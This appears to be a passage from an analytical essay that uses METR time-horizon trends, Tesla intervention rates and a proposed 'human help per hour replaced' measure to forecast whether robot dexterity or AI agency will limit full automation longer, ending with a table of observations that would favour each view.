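METR collected scores on 18 tasks from RLBench, a benchmark for a simulated robot arm, and used the length of a demonstration as the time a human would need. It gave no time horizon for these tasks in its discussion, but listed RLBench among the benchmarks for which someone should first test whether task length predicts difficulty.

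### Measuring the need for help

For driving, METR used a different method that suits robots better. It took the average distance Tesla's software drove before a person had to take over, converted miles into minutes, and multiplied by 0.69. For example, if takeovers happen at random once an hour on average, the car has a 50% chance of driving for about 42 minutes without one.

The same calculation works for a robot in a kitchen or a garage, and it doesn't depend on whether the hard part lasted ten seconds or an hour. It can mislead if the robot is used only in conditions it handles well. METR noted that Tesla owners may switch the software on mainly in conditions they know it can handle. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell what the claim meant. At 30 miles an hour, 3,000 miles would be 100 hours of driving, yet Waymo earned little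 for years afterward.

So the test sites have to be unfamiliar to the robot, and somebody other than the developer should choose them. Help from a remote operator has to count as an intervention. The trials also need to be long, because a robot that works 300 hours without help could still average as few as 100 hours between interventions, by the usual 95% standard. Testing in fifty homes for six hours each would provide those 300 hours, which a company could afford but most university laboratories could not.

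Hours between interventions still leaves out speed, and it doesn't apply neatly to an agent that writes a report overnight. A broader measure covers both kinds of work:

H = minutes of human help ÷ hours of human work replaced

If a robot needs four hours to do what a person does in one, and needs two minutes of help in each of those hours, then H, the minutes of human help per hour of human work replaced, is 8. H is also 8 for a digital agent that completes an analysis that would take a person eight hours, if someone spends a total of 64 minutes on instructions, checking and corrections. The two machines therefore save about the same share of a worker's time, before counting what they cost. Full automation requires H to be close to zero for every job.

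H measures how much help machines need but not which skill they lack. An experiment could identify the missing skill by having a person supply each one separately. In one set of trials, a person plans the job and tells the robot what to do but never touches the controls. In the other, a person steers the robot but only follows the AI's plan. Suppose the robot finishes 20% of repairs alone, 30% with a human planner and 70% with a human at the controls. Dexterity would then be the binding constraint for that robot on that job, whereas agency would be if the last two figures were reversed.

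Researchers have already run many trials of the second kind, usually to collect training data. Running both kinds on the same jobs, chosen by outsiders, would cost little more. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison every year, because the answer could change.

### How long until a year of work

The software trend is long enough to extrapolate. Before November, METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so 16 hours is a cautious starting point. A full-time work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, which is about seven doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend would reach a work-year after 25 months, in January 2029.

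If real work keeps lagging by a factor of 33, as in Naam's comparison for OpenAI, catching up adds about 18 months and moves the date to July 2030. Using METR's newer estimate of about 40 hours (a working week) would bring both dates forward by almost five months, but the dates depend far more on the doubling time.

| Horizon in December 2026 | Doubling time | 2,000 hours on benchmark tasks | 2,000 hours in real work, with a constant 33-fold lag |
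|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3.6 months | January 2029 | July 2030 |
| 40 hours | 3.6 months | August 2028 | February 2030 |
| 16 hours | 7 months | January 2031 | December 2033 |
| 40 hours | 7 months | March 2030 | March 2033 |

The slower rate is plausible. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, attributed the fast pace to companies giving reinforcement learning a larger share of their computing power. That share can't keep rising for long, so the post predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. If the fast pace lasts through 2027 and doublings then take seven months, an agent that starts at 16 hours reaches 2,000 hours in early 2030.

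The lag is the weakest part of the calculation. Naam measured it at 80% success, while the horizons here are for 50%, where the ratio is probably closer to 15. That would mean a delay of 14 months instead of 18. But a constant lag is the optimistic assumption. If the lag doubled every year, the horizon on real work would reach 2,000 hours in early 2032, and if it doubled every six months, at the end of 2035. If the lag grew as fast as the horizons, the horizon on real work would never reach 2,000 hours.

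Faisal reports Naam's finding that the gap has roughly tripled since June. Some of that widening must come from the forecasts Naam used, which assume faster growth than METR measured. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow only about 2.2-fold in the four months to October, when Naam's comparison ends. For the gap between METR's benchmark and real work to triple in that time, agents would have had to get worse at OpenAI's research tasks, but their success rates rose.

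All these dates also rest on the assumption that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails for short tasks, and nobody has tested it for tasks of several months. Most of the tasks behind the trend have clear answers, so an agent with a 2,000-hour horizon could still choose badly when nobody has defined success.

Nobody can do the same calculation for dexterity. METR's series goes back to 2019 and covers dozens of models on largely the same tasks, because testing another model requires only computing time. A robot policy is tied to a particular body, and laboratories replace their robots every few years. People also have to reset the test setup by hand for each attempt. Companies choose their own tasks and change them between models, as the two scores for Google DeepMind's dustpan task show. Anthropic's index gives a yearly pace for physical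 work, but it is based on ratings of what robots can do rather than on trials repeated with successive robots.

Tesla's self-driving software provides the only data series on a physical task in METR's study. Suppose robots now needed help once an hour in unfamiliar places, and the time they could work without help doubled every 20 months, as in the Tesla series. They would take more than 11 years to reach 125 hours. Driving demands little dexterity, however, and Waymo is probably well ahead of Tesla, so this example doesn't forecast progress in robot hands. The result depends heavily on the growth rate, which nobody has measured for robots.

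### What to watch for

An observation helps decide between the two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose someone who expects dexterity to hold back automation longest gave a 60% chance that agents would run six-month projects unsupervised by 2030, and someone who expects agency to do so gave 20%. If agents do run such projects by then, the odds in favor of the first view triple. But both people would expect continued growth in METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete, on tasks with clear answers. Another year of that growth should therefore not change either person's view much.

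If robots still can't assemble a bookcase in 2027, that would be weak evidence that dexterity will hold back full automation longest, because both views are consistent with it. The same failure several years after agents had taken over most office work would be close to decisive.

| Possible finding | View it would favor |
|---|---|
| Agents run open-ended projects for months at many firms with almost no correction, while robots still fail at unfamiliar furniture | Dexterity last |
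| Robots work 100 hours between interventions in unfamiliar homes and garages, while office agents still need correcting every day | Agency last |
| The lag between benchmarks and real digital work stays constant or shrinks through 2028 | Dexterity last, weakly |
| That lag keeps growing, mostly on tasks where success is ill-defined | Agency last, especially judgment |
| Robots finish far more jobs with a person at the controls than with a person planning | Dexterity last |
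| Robots finish far more jobs with a person planning than with a person at the controls | Agency last |
| Agents that automate AI research produce dexterous robots within a year or two | Neither by much, since the gap would be short |
| Agents finish commercial games released after their training | Dexterity last, weakly, because games have clear aims |
| OpenAI's revenue passes $500 billion, mostly from software that people supervise | Fits both |
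| Horizons keep doubling on tasks that a program can check | Fits both |
| Robots spread through warehouses and laundries but do one job each | Fits both |
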